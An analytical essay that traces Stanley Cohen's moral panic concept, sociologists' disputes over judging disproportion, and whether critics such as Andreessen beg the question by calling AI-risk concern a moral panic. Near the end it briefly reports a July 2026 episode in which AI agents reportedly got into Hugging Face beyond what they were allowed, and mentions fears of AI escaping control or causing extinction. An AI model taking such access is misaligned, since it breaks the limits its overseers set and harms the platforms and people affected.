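# Is concern about AI risk a moral panic? Stanley Cohen's concept and the objection that the label begs the question

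## What Stanley Cohen meant by a moral panic, 1972 to 1994

In sociology, a moral panic is a burst of public alarm in which people exaggerate the threat that a person, group or condition poses to society's values. Since 2023, critics including the investor Marc Andreessen have applied the term to the fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause human extinction. People who hold that fear usually answer that the label begs the question, because it assumes the fear is exaggerated, which is the point in dispute. Suppose a driver hears a knocking in the engine and wants to see a mechanic, and a friend says there is no need because the driver is worrying over nothing. The friend is assuming that the engine is fine, which is what the mechanic would check.

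The strength of the reply depends partly on what "moral panic" means, and the meaning has shifted since the sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He developed the concept from one case, a series of disturbances at English seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966.

### The Mods and Rockers

Mods, who followed fashion and rode scooters, and Rockers, who dressed to look tougher and rode motorbikes, were mostly working-class young people. At Easter 1964 a crowd of young people, many from London, came to Clacton, a small east-coast resort with little for them to do. It was the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years, and rumours spread that cafés were refusing to serve some of them. Groups scuffled and threw stones, and those with motorbikes or scooters rode noisily back and forth. Some of the crowd smashed windows and damaged beach huts, and a boy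 let off a starting pistol. Cohen grants that the two days were unpleasant and sometimes frightening. Police arrested 97 people, 24 of whom were charged.

On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* ran a leading report on the story. The *Daily Telegraph* headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups" and the *Daily Mirror*'s was "Wild Ones Invade Seaside". More trouble followed in Brighton, Margate and Bournemouth at Whitsun, the late-spring holiday, and the *Daily Express* described a postcard scene smeared "with blood and violence".

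Cohen called this first press picture the "inventory", a term from disaster research for the stock-taking that follows a flood or a tornado. In the composite he assembled from newspaper reports, gangs of well-off youths from London, drawn from all classes, had invaded on motorbikes and scooters to attack holidaymakers and wreck property, at great cost to the towns. He then checked ten elements of this picture against court reports, the local press, interviews and his own observations.

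Most of it was inaccurate. There were no structured gangs, and most of those involved had come by train or coach or had hitched. The Clacton offenders had an average of 15 shillings on them for the whole weekend. About a tenth of them faced charges involving violence, and one of the other charges concerned an ice cream worth seven pence. At Margate, supposedly one of the most violent events, Cohen found little recorded violence beyond two stabbings and a man being dropped on to a flower bed.

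The damage was also small in money terms. Local authorities put it at £513 in Clacton, £400 in Brighton, £250 in Margate and £100 in Bournemouth. Police overtime in Brighton for that Whitsun weekend came to £2,000. A Brighton paper blamed the youths when deckchair hirings fell by 8,000 one day, but the temperature had dropped by 14°F after a night of rain, and the miniature railway had 2,000 more passengers than the year before. Cohen concedes that court figures understate vandalism, since much of it goes undetected, and that nobody could have observed every incident. His case rests on the size of the gap between the coverage and the events. An assistant editor of the *Daily Mirror* admitted within days that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

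Reporters wrote "boats" when one boat had overturned, and sub-editors put "violence" in the headlines of stories that described none. Cohen did not attribute these distortions to a plot. The papers also assumed that the trouble would recur, and television interviewers asked youths where they would go next. The word "Mod", and objects such as scooters and fur-collared anoraks, came to stand for delinquency.

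The authorities acted on this picture. Police forces cancelled leave and flew in reinforcements. They kept youths who looked like troublemakers penned on the beach, stopped scooter riders to inspect their licences and, in Southend, confiscated belts. In Brighton at Easter 1965 they made more than 110 arrests, most for obstruction or threatening behaviour. Such charges depend heavily on an officer's judgement, and the officer's own conduct can provoke the offence.

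The courts were harsher still. At Margate in 1964 the magistrate, George Simpson, sent the first defendant to prison for three months for threatening behaviour. He told him he was one of a horde of "sawdust Caesars" who, like rats, found courage only in packs. Thirty of the 46 sentences there were fines of £50, when a sample of the Margate offenders took home an average of £11 a week. The following Easter the Brighton magistrates refused bail as a matter of principle. Two juveniles spent eleven days in Lewes Prison before paying fines of £5 each.

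Parliament was slower to become alarmed. In April 1964 the Home Secretary, Henry Brooke, told the House of Commons that some reports from Clacton were "greatly exaggerated" and that existing penalties for vandalism were adequate. After Whitsun he introduced a Malicious Damage Bill to increase the penalties, and said he hoped to have it in force by the August holiday. During the debate two members for seaside towns said their towns had suffered very little damage. The law took effect on 31 July. Cohen saw it as largely a ritual in which politicians showed which side they were on.

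### The definition, folk devils and amplification

Cohen's definition, which opens the book, follows the same course. Occasionally a condition, episode or group of people emerges and others come to define it as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media present it in a stylised, stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand, and recognised experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Then the condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics survive only in folklore, while others change the law or even a society's idea of itself. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides this sequence into six steps and notes that Cohen did not think it inevitable, since it can stop or change direction at any point.

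The "folk devils" of the title are the types of person whom the public sees as embodying the threat, in Cohen's words "visible reminders of what we should not be". Folk devils are recognisable by their dress, which affected how police treated young people. After one round-up in Brighton, police would not let a young person with long hair or jeans out of the railway station until he had convinced them that he lived in the area.

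Cohen also claimed that the reaction can produce more of the behaviour it is meant to stop. He adapted this idea, deviance amplification, from the criminologist Leslie Wilkins. Respectable society notices some odd or minor misconduct and punishes it. The punishment isolates the offenders, who come to see themselves as outsiders, keep company with others like them and offend more. This leads to more punishment, and the cycle repeats.

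The seaside case gives some support for this. At Clacton the main rivalry was between Londoners and youths from the surrounding counties. The split between Mods and Rockers hardened later, which Cohen attributes partly to the publicity. Crowds that had been fairly good-humoured with the police in 1964 were throwing stones at them by August 1965. But when researchers asked the Margate offenders where they had got the idea of going there, 82.3 per cent mentioned friends and only 2.9 per cent mentioned newspapers. In his introduction to the third edition in 2002, Cohen called the connection between moral panics and folk devils the book's "weakest link". Amplification is best treated as a possible effect of a moral panic rather than a necessary part of one.

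### How disproportion entered the definition

Cohen does not state in his opening definition that the reaction must be excessive. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observes that Cohen does not explain there what he means by "panic", and takes him to have meant it in the ordinary sense of a sudden and excessive alarm. Garland's reading must be right, since Cohen's long check of the press reports would have little point otherwise. Yet Cohen also wrote in 1972 that he did not want to imply that the reactions were irrational, even though they involved fantasy and misperception.

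*Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study by Stuart Hall and colleagues of the British alarm over "mugging" in 1972 and 1973, removed the ambiguity. In the passage Garland quotes, they speak of a moral panic when the official reaction is "out of all proportion to the actual threat" and when police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors describe the threat in nearly identical terms. They add that the media must stress the threat's sudden rise and novelty more than a sober appraisal could support. To call the mugging alarm a moral panic, they therefore had to assess the actual threat, and they argued, controversially, that street robbery had not increased.

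Cohen's six steps describe what editors, magistrates and ministers do, so an observer could in principle check for each one without deciding how dangerous the Mods were. Under the 1978 definition, however, anyone who calls a fear a moral panic also claims that the thing feared is much less dangerous than the reaction implies. Sociologists have argued ever since about who can measure the gap between the danger and the reaction, and how.

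In the United States, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the concept into a checklist in *Moral Panics* (1994). Critcher describes its five criteria as follows. Concern is heightened worry about a group's behaviour, which shows up in opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying. Hostility means that people come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society. Consensus is a minimum of agreement, across society or in sizeable parts of it, that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame. Disproportionality means that public concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify. Signs of it include inflated or invented statistics and indifference to equally harmful activities. Volatility means that the panic flares up and dies down quickly, though the same issue may return.

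A researcher can establish four of the five criteria by studying the people who are alarmed. Establishing the fifth, disproportionality, requires knowledge of what they are alarmed about, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda say the whole concept "rests" on this criterion. That knowledge is sometimes easy enough to get. American campaigners in the early 1980s claimed that 1.5 million children went missing each year, and two federal laws followed, in 1982 and 1984. The figure was exaggerated, but others could check it because it described the present. From 1985 journalists attacked the credibility of the larger claims, and attention to the issue declined.

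Garland thinks the five criteria leave out two essential parts of Cohen's idea. One is the moral dimension, including the soul-searching that goes with these episodes. The other is the sense that the conduct is a symptom of something wider. Cohen had found commentators linking the seaside fights to pregnant schoolgirls, marches against nuclear weapons, long hair and contraceptives in slot machines, a theme he labelled "It's Not Only This". Garland's example is the reaction to a run of fatal shootings in London in February 2007. The Conservative politician Alan Duncan listed the shootings with binge drinking, childhood allergies and a shortage of organ donors as signs of "a collapse of authority", while police figures showed gun crime falling. Garland argues that people in such cases fear the loss of a cherished way of life.

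If Garland is right, a fear of purely physical harm is not a moral panic, however exaggerated. Cohen made much the same distinction in 2002. He did not count the British scares over "mad cow disease" and foot and mouth disease as moral panics, because people still saw those risks as mainly technical. He allowed that the distinction would disappear if the public came to see taking a risk as a moral offence in itself.

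### Why some panics succeed

In the 2002 introduction, Cohen also considers why one outrage sets off a panic and another does not, and compares two killings from 1993. The first was in February, when two ten-year-old boys led two-year-old James Bulger away from a shopping centre in Liverpool and beat him to death. Very few children kill other children, and the number was not rising, but within days the case had become a symbol of everything that had gone wrong with Britain. *The Sun* called for "a crusade to rescue a sick society". When the trial judge suggested that violent videos might be part of the explanation, the press focused on the film *Child's Play 3*, and *The Sun* publicly burned horror videos. Police later checked the families' homes and rental records and found that nobody there had watched the film.

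In April of the same year a group of white youths stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a black 18-year-old, at a bus stop in South London. The police knew who the suspects were but failed to bring them to justice. After six years of campaigning, a judicial inquiry under Sir William Macpherson blamed the failure on incompetence, poor leadership and "institutional racism" in the police. The report drew enormous attention, but in Cohen's view the reaction never quite became a moral panic.

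He gives three reasons. A successful panic needs a suitable enemy, a soft target with little power and no easy access to the media. But the police could deny or play down the charges, and the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* took their side. A panic also needs a victim with whom the public can identify, and Cohen thought the public did not see young black men from the inner city that way. Finally, people must agree that the wrong exists throughout society, or soon will unless somebody acts. Newspapers that denied institutional racism in the police were very unlikely to accept that it existed everywhere else.

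None of these conditions concerns how serious the wrong is. Macpherson had documented a grave wrong in a 335-page report, and the panic still did not take hold.

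## How sociologists have argued over whether a feared threat is real, 1986 to 2011

In *Policing the Crisis*, Hall, Critcher and colleagues (1978) based their judgment of the alarm about mugging partly on crime figures, which critics could check. The alarm began in August 1972, when a police officer described the fatal stabbing of an elderly widower near Waterloo Station as "a mugging gone wrong". Three years became the usual sentence for robbery with force, even for teenagers. In March 1973 a court gave one youth from Handsworth in Birmingham twenty years' detention and two others ten years each. Defenders of such sentences said violent crime was rising fast, the courts had become too lenient and only tougher sentences would deter offenders.

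Hall and colleagues tested these claims. Recorded robberies rose by 354 per cent between 1955 and 1965, and by about 98 per cent between 1965 and 1972. They divided each figure by the number of years to get average increases of 35.4 and 14 per cent a year, and concluded that the situation in 1972 was no worse than before and perhaps slightly better. The most widely quoted figure for London muggings, a rise of 129 per cent in four years, came to 32 per cent a year, which was also below the earlier average. The book's figures show that street robbery did increase, although Critcher, one of its authors, later summarised the argument as a claim that it had not. Hall and colleagues denied only that the increase was new or unusually steep.

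### Waddington and the left realists

Waddington (1995), in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, first published in 1986, replied that they had confused rates of change with increments of change. If there were 100 robberies in 1955, a rise of 354 per cent would bring the total to 454 by 1965, an average increase of about 35 a year. A further rise of 98 per cent would bring it to roughly 900 by 1972, an average increase of about 64 a year. The percentage fell because the starting figure was larger, even though the yearly increase almost doubled.

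The averages are also flawed because dividing total growth by the number of years ignores compounding. With compounding, robberies grew by about 16 per cent a year in the first period and 10 per cent in the second, while London muggings grew by about 23 per cent a year. London muggings therefore grew faster than robberies did in the first period, not more slowly as the simple averages suggested.

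Hall and colleagues warned readers about the mugging figures. The law contained no offence called mugging, and they could not reproduce the London series, which the police produced in 1973 and extended back to 1968, from the published robbery figures. But figures that poor are no better evidence of a panic than of a crime wave. Their evidence about the courts was stronger. They cited research showing that the number of prisoners serving fixed terms of seven years or more had roughly doubled between 1960 and 1967, so the belief that judges had become more lenient was wrong.

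Waddington also objected, in a point that applies beyond mugging, that Hall and colleagues gave no criteria for telling a panic from the "sober, realistic appraisal" with which they contrasted the press coverage. Such criteria would need to show how worried people should have been if recorded robberies had multiplied ninefold in seventeen years, and what the police and the courts should have done. Waddington explored the difficulty through the case of racial attacks. Anyone who dismisses alarm about one kind of street violence needs a standard that also determines how much alarm is justified about another.

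Some of the concept's early users also had doubts. Garland points out that they had mostly written about soft drugs, youth styles and minor delinquency, which could plausibly be called harmless. In the 1970s many criminologists took the same attitude to serious crime, and dismissed evidence that crime was rising or that people had reason to feel unsafe. Recorded crime kept rising, and conservatives mocked these criminologists as out of touch. In the 1980s a group of left-wing criminologists who called themselves "left realists" urged their colleagues to take crime seriously. Jock Young, one of their leaders, may have been the first person to use the phrase "moral panic" in print. He later described left realism as a critique of commentators who played down crime by talking of media-made panics and irrational fears.

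The left realists complained that "moral panic" had become a way of dismissing a fear without examining the crime, but they did not show that moral panics never happen.

### Whether anyone can measure proportion

Waddington wanted criteria, but other critics doubted that any could exist. Simon Watney wrote about the reaction to AIDS in *Policing Desire* (1987). According to Garland, he argued that sociologists who call a reaction disproportionate are comparing it only with another representation of reality, and that power and interest decide which representation prevails. In 2002 Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders went further and proposed dropping the concept. Using the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s as their case, they argued that the problems with disproportionality made it "virtually useless" as a guide to analysis.

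These objections reflect a dispute within constructionism, the sociological study of how people come to define something as a social problem. Critcher describes two camps. Strict constructionists hold that nobody can know whether a social problem objectively exists, so sociologists can study only how people define it. Contextual constructionists study both how people define the problem and the condition itself. Cohen writes that the strict version leaves the sociologist as "merely another claims-maker", whereas in the contextual version the sociologist can and should make reality checks.

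A strict constructionist can describe who raised the alarm about muggers, in what language and with what success. But the mugging study's definition of a moral panic includes a claim about the actual threat, and strict constructionists have given up making such claims, so they cannot call an alarm justified either. Only contextual constructionists can use the label as Hall and colleagues defined it, and they have to find out how serious the danger is.

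### Cohen's reply

Cohen took up these criticisms in his 2002 introduction, siding mostly with the contextual camp. He wrote that calling something a moral panic implies that somebody has exaggerated its extent or significance, not that it does not exist or that the people who fear it are hysterical or deluded. He said people can exaggerate a problem in itself, which shows up when one compares their claims with more reliable sources, or exaggerate it relative to more serious problems.

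He then sets out the critics' case. Users of the term assume that the reaction is more severe than the condition warrants. "Why is this just assumed?" he asks, and why should the sociologist's view always be the rational one? It is unclear whether to measure a reaction by its intensity, duration or reach, or how to compare any of these with the gravity of an act. There is also no universal moral scale for judging a response inappropriate.

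Cohen accepts that this would be decisive if we had only individual moral judgements to go on. He says a critic needs a prior commitment to some external goal, such as human rights or equality, to rank one panic as more specious than another. But he thinks that in many cases researchers can and should judge proportion from the facts. His example is people seeking asylum in Britain. Suppose we know what percentage of them made false claims about the risk of persecution over the past three years. Suppose also that officials accepted only a small share of these false claims, say 20 per cent, so about 200 people a year gained asylum falsely. Then the statement that bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country is out of proportion.

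The figures imply about 1,000 false claims a year, of which officials rejected 800. The example works because "flooding" is a claim about quantity, and 200 people a year is very few for a country of nearly sixty million. The example would be harder to apply to the newspapers of the time. In July 2001 the *Daily Express* reported that 20,000 "asylum cheats" had managed to stay in Britain, a hundred times Cohen's invented figure. To settle that disagreement, someone would have to define "cheat" and then find out how many there were. Cohen expects the other side to answer with figures of its own, but does not think this makes the facts irrelevant. Ordinary social science methods can usually test the core factual claims, including those about past trends and projections.

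He is less confident about everything outside those claims. Counting wrecked deckchairs does not capture what the Mods and Rockers meant to people, and no statistic can express symbolism or emotion. One could call a reaction "appropriate" or not, instead of "proportionate", but the more moral nuance "appropriate" carries, the more plainly it reflects the speaker's values. Cohen ends by conceding that the critics have found a real tension. Sociologists of moral panic insist on a universal standard while admitting that people construct the measurements, and they present their choice of which panics to expose as politically neutral.

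So the reply refutes the claim that no one can ever judge whether a reaction is proportionate. It does not provide a general method for judging this, and it works best when the people raising the alarm have made a factual claim that others can check.

### The LSD scare and the tests of disproportion

In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* (2008), Erich Goode argues that Cornwell and Linders contradict themselves. They say that nobody can compare a society's concern with the threat that prompts it, because the two are different kinds of thing. Yet they also say that the fear of LSD, their own example, was a reasonable response to a real danger, which is itself such a comparison. The objection is a good one, though it would not apply to a strict constructionist who offered no opinion about the danger.

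His evidence for disproportion consists mainly of claims that turned out to be false. In 1966 the chairman of New Jersey's drug study commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. News media falsely reported that six young men on LSD had gone blind from staring at the sun. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a paper claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread nationwide. A detailed refutation in 1971 attracted far less attention.

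Goode also compares LSD with alcohol, which provoked no similar outrage in the 1960s even though it can cause hallucinations and delusions and can harm the children of women who drink in pregnancy. This is Cohen's second kind of exaggeration, in which a threat is exaggerated relative to worse problems. The comparison shows that Americans treated the two drugs inconsistently, but not which reaction was wrong, since they may have feared LSD about the right amount and alcohol too little. Goode criticises editors for not asking what proportion of LSD users "went crazy" or jumped off buildings, but he gives no figure himself.

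He ends with a list of clues that a moral panic may be under way. Atrocity stories turn out to be untrue. People present rare bad outcomes as typical, and reporters do not look for evidence that the harm is happening. Speakers use words such as "epidemic", "plague" and "scourge". Politicians propose to suspend constitutional guarantees, and activists attach their own causes to the issue. The false stories and the unrepresentative cases are good evidence, because one can check them against what happened. The other clues are weaker, because people also use alarming words, and governments also take emergency powers, when a threat is real.

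Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, the second edition of their 1994 book, argue that people can exaggerate even a real threat by inflating things such as the number of victims, the financial cost, how widespread the harm is, and how inevitably a small harm leads to a greater one. Drawing on the sociologist Barry Glassner, they note that "road rage" killed only a couple of dozen American motorists a year but worried the public more than drunk driving, which killed about 16,000. They also admit that people in different social groups judge the evidence about proportion by different standards, so those who apply the tests will not always agree.

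Most of these checks depend on past events or claims, such as victims one can count or stories one can trace. Two of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's examples of excessive worry concerned harm that had not yet occurred. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic, and health workers vaccinated a quarter of the population before the government abandoned the programme as unnecessary. In the late 1990s many experts expected computers to fail when the year 2000 arrived, but the problems turned out to be minor and scattered. In both cases the judgement that the worry was excessive came after the event. Even then a good outcome is ambiguous. The computer problems may have been minor because the danger had always been small or because programmers had repaired the important systems in time.

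### Technological risks and the mad cow scare

In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that newer anxieties about environmental and biological threats needed a different model. In Critcher's summary of his argument, moral panics were local, often steered from above, and seemed to have workable remedies, whereas the newer issues are global, often driven from below, and have no definitive solution. Ungar, quoted by Garland, says that moral panics usually focus on the moral failings of dispossessed groups, while the newer disputes set various interest groups against one another over "relatively intractable scientific claims". He concluded that the question of disproportion does not arise in the same way. Cohen could assess the seaside fights from court records and councils' repair bills, but for a nuclear accident that has not happened there are only estimates, and experts may disagree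 about them.

Critcher reports that the sociologist Sean Hier found the two kinds of issue more alike than Ungar did, and expected a society preoccupied with risk to have more moral panics. Garland also thinks the distinction is exaggerated. He points to a large body of research, often neglected by students of moral panic, on how people's sense of a risk differs from the measured risk. That research gives people who study future dangers something better to work with than Goode's clues, though it does not remove the uncertainty about rare or unprecedented events.

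Cohen's own test was whether people saw a risk as a moral problem, not whether they feared it too much. He excluded the mad cow scare because people saw the risk as mainly technical. He also described how a technical dispute can turn moral. When experts disagree, for example about whether the antidepressant Prozac is safe, the argument can move from the drug to the methods of assessing it, and then to the character of the people making the claims and whether they have any right to make them. AIDS was plainly a disease, yet from the start people blamed it on what they saw as the moral failings of gay men and other groups. Cohen cited the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued that how much risk people will accept depends on whom they hold responsible for it.

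### Moral judgement and the missing category

Garland thinks the answer to Watney depends on whether the question is about facts or morality. He thinks researchers can reach something close to firm conclusions about how often people do a thing, how much damage they cause and even how large a risk is, but he sees no way to avoid disagreement about morality. Someone who calls an alarm a moral panic may simply be refusing to take seriously what the alarmed people regard as evil, and choosing between the two views means taking sides.

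Garland's example is Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and planned another to debunk the claim that child pornography on the internet was a major problem. In *Beyond Tolerance* (2001), Jenkins reported that he had been wrong. He had found a great deal of such material, much of it worse than most people could imagine, and was now trying to raise public concern. Garland uses the case to show how an analyst's moral views affect the analysis, since this material was too much even for a libertarian like Jenkins. But the case also shows that a sceptical researcher can discover that a fear is justified, because Jenkins had believed such material was rare and found that it was not.

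Garland thinks the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met every criterion for a moral panic, including disproportionality. Six months after the attacks, a journalist asked Jenkins, Goode and the sociologist Joel Best whether it was one. All three took care not to call it a moral panic, though they agreed that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland grants that nobody then knew how likely further attacks were, but he believes the scholars' main reason was ethical, as they did not want to act as debunkers amid so much grief. About six years after the attacks, other writers had begun to apply the label. Garland attributes the change to cooler emotions, but time had also made the size of the threat easier to judge, so the three were right to wait if uncertainty was what held them back in 2002.

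Garland then points out that sociologists have a term for a moral reaction that goes too far and, from Cohen's later work, "denial" for one that falls short, but no term for one that is about right. Anyone who calls a response excessive must have some idea of what a fitting response would be, yet Garland observes that they rarely state or defend it. Waddington, a less sympathetic critic, had made the same complaint twenty-two years earlier.

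Cohen distinguishes three forms of denial. People may say that nothing happened, that what happened was not what it looked like, or that it was not really bad and can be justified. In his 2002 introduction he describes how British officials met reports of serious abuse in children's homes with disbelief, collusion and cover-up, and how the media failed to sustain any outcry over massacres and torture abroad. He wanted to encourage "something like moral panics" about such things, and suggested deliberately recreating the conditions that had made the Mods and Rockers panic successful, including exaggeration.

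That proposal is odd coming from the man who had exposed the exaggerations of 1964, and it suggests that he could imagine a campaign with the familiar features of a moral panic serving a cause he thought fully justified. In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, a review of the concept's first forty years, David, Rohloff and colleagues say that Critcher would regard a "good" moral panic as a contradiction in terms. Garland finds the word "panic" unhelpful and prefers a righteous, "passionate outrage", a phrase he takes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. David and colleagues add that some scholars may hesitate to apply the label to anger at bankers after 2008, or to worry about climate change, because they consider these problems real.

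Rohloff and Wright (2010), in *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, object that researchers who set out to expose a reaction have already assumed it is misguided. Some definitions make this assumption openly. Greco and Brown, in *The Last Moral Panic*, include an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat in their definition of a moral panic. Critcher defends passing judgement, arguing that assessing claims about social problems is a core function of social science and shouldn't be abandoned because it is difficult. A researcher can satisfy both sides by studying the danger before choosing the label, and by being ready to give the label up, as Jenkins was.

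## How critics came to call AI risk a moral panic, 2023 to 2026

Long before anyone applied the term to AI, it had spread from youth groups to the things young people watched and used, as in the British alarm over horror videos after the Bulger murder. In the 1990s the Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner wrote of "media panics", in which adults blame a new medium such as film or comics for corrupting the young, and "technopanic" later extended the idea to technology in general. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben tried to explain why these episodes recur. In her account, the public grows worried about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists whether it does harm. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the last technology, and a newer one captures attention before they have an answer.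 Orben complained that the research comes too slowly to help, but she did not conclude that the technologies were safe.

### The tech panic cycle and Andreessen's essay

In May 2023, five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the think tank Center for Data Innovation published Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. The paper describes a four-stage cycle in which fear of a new technology rises and then subsides. In the first stage, "Trusting Beginnings", few people outside the field know the technology, and fear stays low until "alarmists" start to warn about it. During "Rising Panic", journalists, politicians and threatened industries repeat the warnings until only the most outrageous claims get attention. "Deflating Fears" follows as people use the technology and find that they like it. By "Moving On", the technology has become ordinary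 and the alarmists have turned to a newer one. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request, in the second stage. They concluded that policymakers should hold off on any new rules aimed directly at it until the hysteria passed.

Their evidence is the history of printed books, recorded sound and film. In the 1920s American newspapers blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. But the history doesn't fit the four stages neatly. By their own dates, the panic over books took hold around 1817 and subsided in the early twentieth century, so a legislature that waited for a similar fear to pass might wait for generations. They also call musicians' fear of losing work to records clearly unfounded by the 1940s. Yet they had just reported that in 1942 records filled 55.9 per cent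 of the music time on American radio, some of which would presumably have gone to live musicians.

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his investment firm a16z published in June 2023, reached a much larger audience. Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a moral panic, which he defines as "a social contagion that convinces people" the technology will destroy the world, or society, or both. He concedes that many technologies have had bad results, so a moral panic does not mean there is nothing to be concerned about. But he calls a moral panic "by its very nature irrational", because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria and makes serious problems harder to confront.

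He does not cite Cohen, and credits the pattern instead to Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new technology. His definition keeps Cohen's element of exaggeration but omits the folk devil and the threatened values. His word "contagion" also implies irrationality, which Cohen had said he did not want to imply.

Andreessen grants that a panic may contain a real concern, so he needs a separate argument that the panic over AI does not. He says that AI is mathematics and code, without the goals that evolution gave living things, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a category error. He also calls the fear unscientific because those who hold it do not say what would prove them wrong. His "panic" covers much more than extinction, since he also rejects the fears that AI will ruin society with harmful content, destroy jobs or widen inequality. He accepts, however, that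 AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, were more careful with their label. Their paper for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, uses Thierer's 2013 definition of a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies. This definition does not require the response to be excessive. They say that the label does not mean the technology is harmless, and that many critics of AI have made levelheaded arguments. They object to rhetoric that frightens politicians into extreme measures. They trace the rise of this rhetoric from June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared a chatbot sentient, to June 2023, when *Time* ran a cover with the words "The End of Humanity".

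Their signs of a technopanic include quasi-religious language, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls and silence about what those controls would cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, clearly showed the third sign when he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But their examples of extreme rhetoric also include the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that a superintelligent system would probably cause extinction because it was competent and had the wrong goals, not because it had turned evil. Tegmark may be mistaken, but he is making a claim about how such a system could fail, and readers cannot judge from its tone whether it is exaggerated.

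### The argument from past scares

Grady and Castro, and to some extent Andreessen, argue that people have panicked about one new technology after another, that those fears proved unfounded, and that fears about AI are therefore probably unfounded too. This argument works only if their examples are a fair sample of new technologies and of the warnings people gave about them.

The history of the telephone counts against the claim that every important technology sets off a panic. Andrew Heisel, writing in *The New York Times* in March 2026, reported on a review of more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that contained "telephone" or "phone" during the telephone's first thirty years. Heisel found no evidence of panic, although the telephone gave people plenty to dislike. Claude Fischer had reached much the same conclusion in *America Calling*, a history of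 the telephone.

Some people did complain about the telephone. Smithsonian Magazine quotes an early critic who warned against using it for the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and reports that businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line. Someone who collected only remarks like these could make it look as if there had been a telephone panic much like the one over novels. Heisel's search is better evidence because it included dull headlines as well as alarming ones. Since it covers only one technology, it can refute the claim that every new technology causes a panic, but not the claim that most do.

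Victorian "railway madness" shows another way in which old fears come to look sillier than they were. In the 1860s and 1870s British newspapers ran stories about men whom the noise and jolting of trains had supposedly driven insane. The medical theory was wrong, but the danger from other passengers was real. People sat in closed compartments and could not get out or call for help between stations, and in 1864 a robber murdered Thomas Briggs in one. Four years later Parliament reduced the danger by requiring railway companies to give passengers on longer non-stop journeys a way to alert the crew.

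Pessimists Archive has this kind of selection problem. Freethink's contributor page for Louis Anslow, the archive's author, describes it as a project about the hysteria, technophobia and moral panic that "often" greet new technologies. "Often" is a weaker claim than Andreessen's "every", but a project that collects alarms because they now look foolish cannot show how often alarms are right. That would require also counting warnings such as those from public-health scientists about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and those about damage to the ozone layer that led to an international treaty in 1987.

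Even a complete count of past alarms about technology would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any record of past extinction fears will contain only those that did not come true, however large the danger was. The history is a good reason to distrust lurid headlines about a new technology, but it does not show how dangerous the technology is.

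### Alarm from inside the industry

By September 2026, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for the development of advanced AI to slow down. Publishers and record companies, by contrast, did not usually start the past scares about novels and jazz. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) made the industry's part in the alarm central to their account in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, published that November. They cite Cohen and think the alarm follows his model on the surface, with sensational coverage, expert warnings and demands for exceptional controls.

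They say the panic over AI departs from Cohen's model in two ways. Cohen's moral entrepreneurs condemned other people's conduct, whereas the main proponents of the idea of catastrophic AI risk are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies. The panic is also directed at a fictional, humanlike and hugely capable version of commercial software, and stigmatises no marginalised group of people.

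In their view, the alarm works as marketing. A company that says its product could destroy civilisation is also telling investors that the product is immensely powerful and inevitable. The same companies ask for vast amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight so that they can build it before China does. Strict licensing and costly safety rules may also benefit these companies, since smaller rivals would find it harder to afford compliance.

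Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that the alarm diverts attention from present harms. They draw on the mugging study by Hall and colleagues, which they read as showing that elites in a crisis redirect public frustration towards a visible target. In their view, people debating whether a future system might escape control neglect the strain on power grids and water supplies, the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and creative work, and surveillance. Conflicts over who benefits and who is harmed then look like engineering problems for the companies' own experts to solve. Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They say that calling the agents "rogue" made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the software.

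Much of Luccioni and LaCroix's argument concerns the vagueness of the word "AI", and they regard many of the anxieties behind the panic as justified. Their claim about who leads the alarm is too strong, at least for its early years. The people Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quoted from 2023 include Yudkowsky, Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and the newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan, none of whom ran a leading AI company. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention open letters with thousands of signatures.

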